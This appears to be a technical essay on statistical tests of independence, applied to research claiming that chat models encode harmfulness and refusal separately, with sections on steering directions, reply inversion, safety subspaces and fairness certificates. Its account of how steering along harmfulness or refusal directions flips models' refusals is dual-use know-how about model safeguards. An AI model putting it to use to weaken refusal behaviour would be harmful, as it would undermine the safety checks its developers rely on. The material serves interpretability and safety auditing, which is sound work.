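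He et al. studied why conditional tests fail on ordinary data, where hidden digits are an unlikely explanation. They analyzed the kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI), which separately predicts the features of X and Y from Z, then tests whether the prediction errors covary. They prove that if the best possible predictions were known, a simple threshold would give a valid test that detects every dependence with enough data. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from having to estimate the predictions. If both regressions miss the same part of Z's influence, that part remains in both sets of errors and looks like a direct relation between X and Y.

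The test also needs a kernel for Z, which determines how evidence from different topics is combined. Suppose the prediction errors have a correlation of 0.5 for legal texts and −0.5 for medical texts. If the two topics are equally common and the errors vary equally in both, the average covariance is zero, and a test that only averages over Z will miss the relation. A better kernel for Z can detect it, but He and colleagues found that choosing the kernel to increase power also tended to increase false alarms.

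### What a large p-value means

The p-value of a permutation test is the share of orderings that score at least as high as the real one. It is not the probability that X and Y are independent. Under independence, all p-values are about equally likely, so a p-value of 0.9 is no more typical of independent data than one of 0.2.

A failure to reject is stronger evidence of independence when the test has more power. Suppose an auditor has 60 pairs and initially thinks it equally likely that X and Y are independent or that Y = X² in every coordinate. Independent data pass a test at the 5 per cent level about 95 per cent of the time. With 5 coordinates, dependent data pass Gaussian HSIC only 0.2 per cent of the time in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, so a pass raises the probability of independence from 50 to 99.8 per cent. With 30 coordinates, dependent data pass 64 per cent of the time, so a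 pass raises the probability only to 60 per cent. If the alternative is Y = log|X| with 30 coordinates, a pass raises it to 52 per cent.

The p-value could be the same in all three cases, but it would be strong evidence for independence only in the first, and only against that one alternative.

An upper limit on HSIC is more informative than a large p-value because it also limits covariance. If f and g are functions of norm at most 1 in the families that the kernels define, the covariance between f(X) and g(Y) is at most √HSIC. Xu and colleagues show in an appendix that, for kernels that never exceed 1, changing one of m pairs moves the unbiased estimate of HSIC by at most 32/m. If the kernels were fixed in advance, a standard inequality then gives an upper limit on HSIC. For a million pairs, we can be 95 per cent confident that HSIC is at most the estimate plus 0.04. If the estimate is zero,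 this means that no such f and g have a covariance above about 0.2.

That limit is loose, but it holds in any dimension and covers every function in the two families at once. It does not bound mutual information. Two variables that share only their fifteenth decimal place have 3.3 bits of mutual information, yet they would almost certainly pass the test.

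## Harmfulness and refusal in chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a model need not represent a request's harmfulness and its own refusal in the same way. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 that models represent the two separately. If so, developers could use the harmfulness signal to detect harmful requests that a model fails to refuse, and the researchers propose a detector that does this. They do not claim that the two representations are statistically independent, although readers could easily take "separately" to mean that.

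### Two positions in the prompt

A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark where the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's hidden states at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. Their two reference clusters came from harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless instructions that it accepted. The informative cases were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

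At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions were closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness, but at the last token of the prompt, they were closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models mainly encode harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. But *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. The model may have misjudged whether the exceptions were harmful, so that the states there still cluster by perceived harmfulness.

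The states at the end of the prompt may encode harmfulness even if they cluster by refusal. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 3 for refusal and −3 for acceptance, and the second is 1 for harmful instructions and −1 for harmless ones. The reference clusters are then at (3, 1) for refused harmful instructions and (−3, −1) for accepted harmless ones. A harmful instruction that the model accepts is at (−3, 1), which is 2 units from the accepted cluster and 6 from the refused one. Similarly, a harmless instruction that the model refuses is closer to the refused cluster. Both fall in the cluster that matches the model's response because distance depends mostly on the coordinate that varies most, but the second coordinate still separates harmful from harmless instructions perfectly.

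The complete hidden states at the two positions share information. The template's tokens are the same for every prompt, so by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, each final-layer state determines the instruction in exact arithmetic. The two states therefore share the instruction's full entropy. Any claim of separation has to be about something smaller, such as single directions within those states.

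### The reply-inversion experiment

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the average state for harmful instructions minus the average state for harmless ones, measured at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction, measured at the end of the prompt, points from accepted prompts to refused ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only around 0.1.

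Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states as it runs. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so this test could not tell the two apart. The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite answers. They followed each instruction with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The typical answers were:

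| Instruction | No steering | Steering with harmfulness | Steering with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

For harmless instructions, the harmfulness and refusal directions led to opposite answers. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction is not just another way to trigger a refusal.

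The evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged is weaker. Steering with it also turned the correct "Certainly" for harmful instructions into "No", so it may promote the word "No" whatever the instruction. If steering also made a harmless instruction seem slightly more harmful to the model, this push towards "No" could hide the change. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, its authors confirm that the "refusal rate" in this experiment is the rate of answering "No". They add that without the forced choice, a model steered towards refusal sometimes ignores the question and declines to help.

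### Information shared through the labels

The whole purpose of safety training is to make refusal depend on harmfulness. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and it refuses 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones:

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless | 50 | 450 |

The model refuses 500 prompts in all, so the refusal label R has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the harmfulness label A is known, the remaining uncertainty about R is that of a 90–10 split, 0.47 bits. Therefore

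I(A; R) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Now let X be any representation that reveals A, and Y any representation that reveals R. By the data processing inequality, applied once to each,

I(X; Y) ≥ I(A; R) = 0.53 bits

X and Y can come from any layers and be at any angle to each other, and they don't have to reveal the labels perfectly. If a probe on X recovers A 95 per cent of the time, a probe on Y recovers R 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are random and unrelated, X and Y still share at least 0.33 bits of information.

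Better safety training raises the lower bound on the information shared by representations of harmfulness and refusal. If a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful prompts and 1 per cent of harmless ones, the harmfulness and refusal labels share 0.92 bits. The two representations can then be independent only if at least one of them predicts its label poorly.

An auditor can remove this source of dependence by balancing the data. If the auditor takes 50 prompts from each cell of the table, the model refuses half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones in the resulting set of 200. The harmfulness and refusal labels then share no information, so they no longer force X and Y to share any. If X and Y are still dependent, the auditor has to look for another cause.

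Balancing doesn't show that X and Y are independent, because they may share information about something else. Suppose the balanced prompts cover four topics, equally common in every cell, and X records harmfulness and topic while Y records refusal and topic. X and Y then share 2 bits of information. The shared information can also be about something as trivial as punctuation. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every harmful prompt in one popular dataset ended with a full stop, while almost no prompt in a popular harmless dataset did. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two datasets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before measuring anything.

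The balanced sample also represents a different population. Exceptions make up 10 per cent of the original prompts but 50 per cent of the balanced ones, and they are probably unusual in other ways, such as ambiguity or alarming words. A finding of independence in the balanced sample would not carry over to ordinary use, where the labels share 0.53 bits of information. If the claim is only that X and Y are unrelated once harmfulness is known, the auditor needs a test of conditional independence.

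Balancing also matters for finding the directions. A common method subtracts the average state for harmless prompts that a model accepts from the average for harmful prompts that it refuses. Harmfulness and refusal both change in this comparison, so the resulting direction may mix them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this direction is very stable. Directions from 100 small random subsets of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from about 20,000 prompts. But this direction is distinct from the one that separates refused from accepted prompts when all of them are harmless, so stability doesn't show that a direction represents refusal alone.

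### Perpendicular directions can be dependent

A cosine of 0.1 means that two directions are about 84 degrees apart, but it does not show that they carry almost unrelated information. Let H be a random hidden vector, and let w and c be two fixed directions. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) proves that in three or more dimensions, the readings w·H and c·H can be dependent even when w and c are perpendicular, and can be independent even when w and c are not perpendicular.

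For perpendicular directions with dependent readings, they draw H uniformly from the surface of a sphere and use two of its coordinates. In three dimensions,

H₁² + H₂² + H₃² = 1

If H₁ is 0.9, H₂ must lie between −0.44 and 0.44, but if H₁ is 0, H₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. The coordinates are uncorrelated by symmetry, so a linear regression of one on the other has an R² of 0. Each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, with density 1/2, and their joint density is 1/(2π|H₃|), so the ratio of the joint density to the product of the separate densities is 2/(π|H₃|). The mutual information is the average of this ratio's logarithm, which is 1 + ln(2/π) nats, or 0.79 bits.

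This dependence almost disappears in a space with thousands of dimensions, because two coordinates then barely constrain each other. Correlated labels are a more important cause of dependence in practice. If a model represents harmfulness along one direction and refusal along a perpendicular one, the readings along the two directions still share 0.53 bits of information for the 1,000 prompts above.

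For the converse, let U and V be independent standard normal variables and let H = (U, V − U). The direction (1, 0) gives the reading U and the direction (1, 1) gives V. These readings are independent even though the directions are only 45 degrees apart. In general, if H is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the readings along w and c are independent exactly when wᵀΣc = 0. Perpendicularity guarantees this only in special cases, such as when H varies equally in all directions. The angle between w and c is therefore not enough to establish independence, which also depends on how the model's states vary across prompts.

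Whether a cosine is small enough to be even geometrically notable depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.1 would be unusually large. But hidden states may vary substantially in far fewer dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured about 15 effective dimensions at the token where OLMo-3 commits to a reply. It found a cosine of 0.10 there between the direction for refusing and the direction for disapproving moral judgements, and interprets this as active separation. However, in 15 equally important dimensions, about 29 per cent of random pairs would have a cosine at least that close to zero.

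The choice of layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) finds that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and then drops through the late layers. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares the harmfulness direction with the change in hidden state that accompanies refusal and finds a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer.

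Two directions can measure the same thing and still be separated by a large angle. Llorente-Saguer fitted two directions to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in each of four small chat models. One used the largest value of each coordinate across the instruction's tokens, and the other used the state at the last token of the prompt. The directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, but each still distinguished the prompts well when applied to states extracted the other way, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.91 and 0.99. Zhao and colleagues' two directions also come from different token positions, which may account for part of the angle between them.

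A large angle between two directions also does not rule out a causal link between them. Only 10 per cent of the length of OLMo-3's refusal direction lies in a subspace that Reblitz-Richardson associates with moral content. But swapping parts of that subspace between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs showed that refusal responds to a single harm direction within it. This is possible because later layers can use information from one direction to write a result along another.

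### What interventions establish

Reply inversion is an intervention, so it provides evidence about causal effects that cosine similarity cannot. But it can't establish that two signals are statistically independent, because they can have separate effects and still predict each other. Steering also breaks the usual relation between the signals, so it can't measure how strong that relation is.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, show that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent under intervention either. Changing a state along one direction can alter how later, nonlinear layers change it along a perpendicular one. They therefore define two directions as representationally independent if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected across layers, and they find several refusal directions that meet this stricter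 definition. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also distinguishes the angle between directions from their independence under intervention. It studies two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, whose directions have a cosine of 0.252, and presents evidence that they have distinct roles because intervening on each direction mainly affected its own kind of refusal.

Features that look separate by correlation can also become entangled under steering. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then studied the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden vector as a longer list of features that are mostly zero. The features looked well separated by correlation because most predicted only one concept, although fully capturing a concept generally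 took about ten features.

The researchers then set the feature most correlated with each concept to five times its usual maximum and measured the effects with probes on the final layer. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target concept by the total change in unrelated ones. Across three kinds of autoencoder and both models, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the unrelated concepts together usually changed more than the target. That total covers seven to nine other concept values, so the side effects, though substantial, were smaller than the raw score might suggest. A score of 0.5, for example, would mean that each value changed about a quarter as much as the target.

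Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. The features therefore did not interact, but each affected several concepts, so an auditor who checked only for interactions would have wrongly called them separate. Reply inversion also measures only one outcome, the choice between "Certainly" and "No". A fuller test would steer each direction by several amounts and record the changes in harmfulness, refusal and several unrelated concepts.

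Finding no effect can also mislead, because a model may keep information that its output no longer shows. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct the features. Two features, A and B, lay in opposite directions along the same axis. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the rest of the network to remove B from its output. Across 100 models, the area under the ROC curve for detecting B from the output averaged 0.505, where chance is 0.5.

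Restoring one parameter, the offset (bias) for B's output, raised this to 0.815. B's presence still increased the input to the ReLU, but training had lowered the offset so far that this input stayed below zero, where a ReLU outputs 0. In networks that used GELU, a smooth activation function, training shrank B's output about twentyfold, but the output still ranked inputs by B's presence as well as before.

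Samanta and colleagues point out that freezing the encoder guaranteed that the information survived in the hidden state. When they let the encoder learn as fast as the rest of the network, restoring the offset no longer helped, and a linear probe on the hidden state scored 0.511, compared with 0.867 for the frozen encoder. More flexible predictors still detected some information about B. A chat model's hidden states may therefore contain information about whether a request is harmful even when its reply shows no sign of it.

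### The search for a safety subspace

A stronger claim than Zhao and colleagues' is that safety has its own subspace, which developers could protect or edit without affecting anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They found none in the weights, which are the same for every prompt, or in the activations, the hidden states that each prompt produces.

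For the weights, they subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version. The main directions of this difference, called the alignment update, were their candidate safety subspace. They then trained the safe model further, either on useful maths problems or on harmful instructions and responses, and measured how much of each new update Δ lay in the candidate subspace:

energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

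Here P projects onto the subspace, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. If harmful training mainly disturbed a safety subspace, harmful updates should retain more energy after projection than useful ones. Instead, the retained energy rose steadily with subspace size, at about the same rate for both kinds of update and for random subspaces.

Updates restricted to the candidate directions affected behaviour more strongly than updates with equal energy in random directions. Useful updates improved maths performance more, and harmful updates increased harmfulness more. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions matter for learning in general rather than for safety. When they trained models on a mixture with 20 per cent harmful data and removed the candidate directions from the update, harmfulness fell, but so did maths performance.

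Their other measure, mode subspace overlap, doesn't need a candidate subspace. For each of two matrices, it takes the fewest main directions that account for a chosen share of the energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are these directions, k₁ and k₂ in number, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, with 100 and 200 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap is about 0.05.

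All pairs of weight updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. The harmful and useful updates overlapped most, whereas a shared safety subspace should have produced the most overlap between the harmful and alignment updates, since those two change safety in opposite ways. In models trained only on safe responses, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

To compare activations, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last generated token for 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two collections of harmful prompts. The maths and harmful states again overlapped more than expected by chance. In some models, they overlapped more than the states from the two harmful collections did with each other.

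These results count against the idea that a safety subspace is isolated from the rest of a model, but they don't measure statistical dependence. A weight update is a fixed matrix, so it has no joint distribution with anything across prompts. The activation comparison uses different prompts for each matrix, so there are no pairs (x, y) to test for dependence.

Harmful and harmless prompts can also be clearly distinguishable when their overlap is high. Let N be standard normal, and suppose harmful prompts have states (1, N) and harmless ones (−1, N). Both sets span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. Real models seem to resemble this example to some extent. With 100 training examples per class, Llorente-Saguer found a linear direction in each of 12 models that separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an average area under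 the ROC curve of 0.982.

Like linear CKA, mode subspace overlap can miss a direction with little variance. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 was in the lowest tenth by variance. Activations could therefore contain the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues describe, each with a different effect on behaviour, even if harmful and useful prompts share the same main directions.

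## Representations with few possible values: bounding every probe at once

A chat model's hidden state can take so many values that an auditor will almost never see the same one twice. For such representations, no sample alone can put a useful upper limit on what an unlimited probe might extract. But if an encoder has only 64 possible outputs, or codes, each will appear many times in a large sample. A probe is then a table with 64 entries, and the auditor can use counts from the sample to find out how good the best table could be.

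### FARE

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to fairness. One organisation publishes a code representing each person, and others train classifiers on the codes. *FARE* certifies an upper limit on unfairness, defined as the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. The limit holds for every classifier that anyone could train on the codes.

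The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into groups called leaves by splitting on one feature at a time. Everyone in a leaf gets the same code. Ordinary training chooses splits so that people in the same leaf tend to share the label being predicted. FARE also favours leaves in which the two protected groups are equally common, and a weight sets the balance between the two aims.

Let p₀(i) and p₁(i) be the shares of groups 0 and 1 that receive code i. The best attacker guesses, for each code, the group with the larger share. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is

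A = ½ × sum over i of max(p₀(i), p₁(i))

No classifier can have a gap above 2A − 1, because an attacker could use its predictions as guesses about group membership. Suppose three codes go to 50, 30 and 20 per cent of one group and to 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the other. The larger share for each code is 50, 30 and 40 per cent. A is half their total, or 60 per cent, so no gap can exceed 20 points. A classifier that accepts only people with the first code reaches that limit, since it accepts 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other.

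The true shares are unknown, so FARE allows for sampling error in three steps:

- It bounds how common each group is overall, with a 0.5 per cent chance of error.
- For each code, it bounds the share of people who belong to each group, using data that played no part in training the tree. The chance of any error across all the codes is 4 per cent.
- It averages these bounds over a third set of people, with another 0.5 per cent chance of error.

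The certificate therefore holds with 95 per cent confidence for any data distribution and any type of classifier, but it requires independent draws from the population in which people will use the codes.

In one test on health records, the protected attribute was whether a patient was over 60. A small neural network trained on the codes predicted the severity of patients' other illnesses with 79.3 per cent accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points, while the certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same codes, including 12 trained to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the neural network, but every gap was below 39.1 points.

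More codes preserve more information but loosen the certificate. With the settings that most favoured accuracy, raising the maximum number of codes from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6 to 81.2 per cent. The measured gap fell from 8.1 to 5.8 points, yet the certificate rose from 13.8 to 30.3. With the settings that most favoured fairness, the certificate rose only from 2.8 to 8.2 points, but accuracy was lower, at 73.5 to 77.7 per cent.

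If the two groups are equally common, the certificate also limits mutual information. When the best guess for a code is right with probability a, the remaining uncertainty about the group is the binary entropy H(a), which is at least 2(1 − a) bits. Averaging over the codes gives

I(code; group) ≤ 1 − 2(1 − A) = 2A − 1 bits

This is the upper bound needed to claim separation. It holds for every probe, including one with unlimited computing power. Encrypting the codes does not change the bound, since encryption only renames them.

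### The cost of more codes

A simpler calculation shows how much data such a bound needs. Suppose there are k codes, and an auditor draws n people from one group. The L1 error is the sum, over all codes, of the absolute difference between the observed share and the true share. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, cite an earlier result that implies

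P(L1 error ≥ ε) ≤ (2^k − 2) e^(−nε²/2)

With 64 codes, 50,000 people per group and a 2.5 per cent chance for each group that its error exceeds ε, solving for ε gives 0.044. Both groups' errors are therefore below 0.044 with 95 per cent confidence. Each group's error can raise the best possible accuracy by at most a quarter of ε, or 1.1 points, so the auditor adds 2.2 points to the best accuracy in the observed counts.

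Even if the codes are independent of the group, chance differences between the two samples make the observed best accuracy exceed 50 per cent. The table assumes independence, equally common codes and 50,000 people per group.

| Codes | Typical observed best accuracy | Added for sampling error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50.5% | 1.2 points | 51.7% |
| 64 | 51.0% | 2.2 points | 53.2% |
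| 256 | 52.0% | 4.3 points | 56.3% |
| 1,024 | 54.0% | 8.4 points | 62.5% |

For 64 codes, the auditor could report that no attacker exceeds 53.2 per cent accuracy and that a code holds at most 0.064 bits about the group. Keeping the allowance at 2.2 points with 1,024 codes would take about 742,000 people per group. A single 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so with 50,000 people per group the allowance would be 67 points and the limit would be useless.

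The auditor must fix the encoder before drawing the data. Someone who certifies 20 encoders on the same sample and publishes the best result should divide the 5 per cent chance of error among all 20.

The limit also applies to only one code per person. If an attacker could guess a writer's group from one message with 53.2 per cent accuracy, and the errors on different messages were independent, a majority vote over 101 messages would be right about 74 per cent of the time. Information the attacker already has can also increase leakage. If recipients know the task label, FARE can run the same procedure separately within each label.

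### Certificates with narrower guarantees

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, a method intended to give guarantees for continuous representations. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. FRG trains an encoder and an adversary on one part of the data, then uses the adversary's predictions on another part to calculate an upper limit on the gap. If this limit is too high, FRG returns no encoder.

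Luo and colleagues report that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gaps they were meant to guarantee. FRG kept gaps within the chosen limit in at least 90 per cent of runs, as intended, including on tasks where the goal was to predict the protected attribute. But its theorem assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice the adversary is a trained network, so the calculated limit covers only that network's gap on new data. A stronger attacker could exceed it, much as fresh attackers succeeded after adversarial training on tweets.

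*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee. It limits only what logistic classifiers can extract about the protected attribute, which can remain in the representation.

A certificate may also cover the wrong attribute. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), an audit of models trained on brain recordings, proves that a bound on how well an attacker can identify individuals does not bound leakage of other attributes. A single bit that records gender, for example, lets an attacker pick the right person out of 500 men and 500 women only 0.2 per cent of the time, but it reveals gender completely.

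### Limits set by design

Some limits on what a representation can reveal hold for every attribute and can be calculated without data. A representation with k possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k bits, so it cannot share more information than that with any other variable. With 64 codes, the limit is 6 bits, which is too little to identify one person among 1,000 reliably but more than enough to reveal a binary attribute. The limit also applies to useful information. FARE's most accurate encoders came within 1.5 points of a classifier trained on the original features, but 6 bits could not hold the information a language model needs from a prompt.

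Added noise can limit a continuous representation. Suppose the system clips each coordinate to between −1 and 1, then adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The clipped coordinate has a variance of at most 1, so the noisy one has a variance of at most 1 + σ². A Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance, and the uncertainty that remains once the clipped value is known is the entropy of the noise. The information per coordinate is therefore at most

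½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²)

With σ = 10, this limit is 0.0072 bits per coordinate, so the total for 768 coordinates is at most 5.5 bits for any encoder and any probe. If the attacker can average 50 independently noisy copies of the same vector, the limit rises to 225 bits. An attacker who can reproduce the noise, for instance by learning the random seed, can subtract it.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) argues that when there are many possible outputs, upper bounds on leakage must come from the architecture. It recommends differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that changing the protected input can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^δ. If the protected input is itself a balanced binary attribute, no attacker can guess it with accuracy above e^δ/(1 + e^δ), which is 52.5 per cent for δ = 0.1. The δ's of successive releases add up, so ten releases at δ = 0.1 raise the limit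 to 73 per cent.

### A robot with two encoders

Developers sometimes separate two functions by giving each its own encoder. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study a simulated robot, a ball that must reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or a block. A planner proposes actions using the latent of a world model, a network trained to predict what happens next. A safety filter then accepts each action or makes the ball brake. The filter can use the planner's latent, the latent of a world model also trained on safety labels, or the latent of a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

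To compare these designs, Mootz and colleagues divide each latent into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 groups. Each combination of a cluster and an action group is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell that also contains an unsafe action.

The paper proves that a filter which makes one decision per cell, and accepts no unsafe action in the data, must refuse at least this share of the safe actions. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action, including all the safe actions in that cell. Refusing only those cells achieves the minimum.

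The filters they ran applied trained classifiers to the full latent rather than to cells, with thresholds set to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

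The separate encoder clearly made safe and unsafe actions easier to distinguish. But overlap measures how well a latent supports safety decisions at a chosen resolution. With 200 clusters instead of 100, overlap fell to 84–86 per cent for the planner's latent and 37 per cent for the safety latent. If every action had its own cluster, overlap would be zero for any latent.

Mootz and colleagues do not claim that the planner's latent and the safety latent are independent, and the design gives no reason to expect it. Both encoders receive the same camera frames and the same measurements of the ball's position and velocity, and the safety latent includes those measurements unchanged. If the ball visits the maze's seven open squares equally often, and each latent is enough to determine which square it is in, the latents share at least log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Using separate weights for the encoders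 does not prevent this overlap. Giving one encoder only the camera frames and the other only the motion sensor data would not prevent it either, because the camera also shows the ball.

The planner's latent may still contain the information it seems to lack. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. In every pair, the planner's latents for the two scenes fell in the same cell, and the filter gave both scenes the same decision. But the median distance between the two latents was about 0.001 per cent of the typical distance between scenes from different pairs, rather than zero. A probe that magnified such differences might recover the block's position.

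The cells also do not limit how much information the filter can get, because it reads the full latent. If the system passed on only the cluster number, the filter could get at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, from the latent.

### Testing for approximate independence

When the design sets no useful limit, an auditor can still use an equivalence test to check whether dependence is below a tolerable level. The null hypothesis is that the dependence is at least that large. Rejecting it is evidence that the dependence is smaller, and the test limits the chance of reaching this conclusion wrongly. In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is independence, so a non-significant result may only reflect low power.

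If two representations each have only a few possible values, the auditor can count how often each pair of values occurs. Ostrovski (2026), in *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, divides each pair's frequency by the frequency expected under independence. One version of the test measures how far these ratios typically deviate from 1.

For two representations with five equally common values each, a test on 10,000 independent pairs has a 90 per cent chance of showing that the typical deviation is below 5.0 per cent. The mutual information is then at most 0.0036 bits. With 100 pairs, the test has the same chance of showing only that the deviation is below 52 per cent, which allows up to 0.34 bits. The test is less reliable when some values are rare. In one simulation, it wrongly confirmed approximate independence up to 13 per cent of the time instead of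 the intended 5 per cent.

For continuous data, *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) measures the distance between two distributions with a kernel. HSIC is the square of such a distance, between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if independent, so the same reasoning applies. The paper's more cautious test adds an allowance for sampling error to the measured distance and declares equivalence only if the total is below the margin. A version based on a normal approximation declared equivalence too often when the margin was small.

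Liu and Gandy also suggest using the data to choose the smallest margin that gives an 80 per cent chance of confirming equivalence when the two distributions are identical. They tried this on images of the digit 1, mixing a growing share of 3s into one of the two samples. The cautious test kept false confirmations under control and confirmed equivalence almost every time when there were no 3s.

This way of choosing the margin has a serious drawback for a claim of separation, however, because the margin widens as the auditor collects less data, so a small study can pass as easily as a large one. The auditor should instead fix the margin in advance, according to how much leakage would matter in use. A simple equivalence test can then check whether the upper limit on HSIC, which for a million pairs is the estimate plus 0.04, falls below that margin. With a margin of 0.05, the estimate would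 have to be below 0.01 to pass, and passing would still not limit mutual information.

Dette and Kroll (2024), in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*, also set a threshold, because they consider exact independence rare in practice. But their null hypothesis is that the dependence is at or below the threshold. Rejecting it shows that the dependence is too large, but failing to reject it doesn't show that the dependence is small. A claim of separation requires swapping the null and alternative hypotheses.

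### Planted dependence

An HSIC or distance correlation value is often hard to interpret in terms of leakage. An auditor can make this easier by adding known dependences to the data and checking which ones the tests detect. *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function* (2021) does this in simulations, giving each coordinate of one vector a chosen correlation with the matching coordinate of another.

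With real representations, the auditor first shuffles the y's so that the pairs are unrelated. Otherwise, a dependence already in the data could make the tests look more sensitive than they are. The auditor then plants a dependence, runs all the tests and attackers, and repeats this with new shuffles and weaker dependences. The auditor reports the weakest dependence that the tests detect in at least 80 per cent of runs. With only 100 runs, 80 detections are consistent with a true detection rate of about 71 to 87 per cent.

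The auditor should plant several forms of dependence, because each type of test has different blind spots.

| Form | How to plant it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add a small multiple of one coordinate of X to one of Y | Linear CKA, if those coordinates have little variance |
| Thinly spread | Add a much smaller multiple to every coordinate | Neural estimates of mutual information |
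| Change in spread | Add noise to Y whose size depends on X | Regression with squared error |
| Exclusive-or | Add a small amount to Y when two coordinates of X have the same sign, and subtract it otherwise | Linear probes and tests of single coordinates |
| Rare | Copy a coordinate of X into Y for a few inputs only | Any test whose sample contains too few of those inputs |

A test can detect a rare dependence only if the sample includes at least one affected input. A sample of 10,000 pairs has at least an 80 per cent chance of including one only if the dependence affects at least one input in about 6,200.

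If the tests can detect some form of dependence only when it is stronger than the tolerable margin, they cannot support the claim for that form. If they can detect every planted form at the margin and they find nothing in the real pairs, the auditor has good evidence against dependences of those forms and strengths. The evidence does not extend to other forms, such as an encrypted copy.
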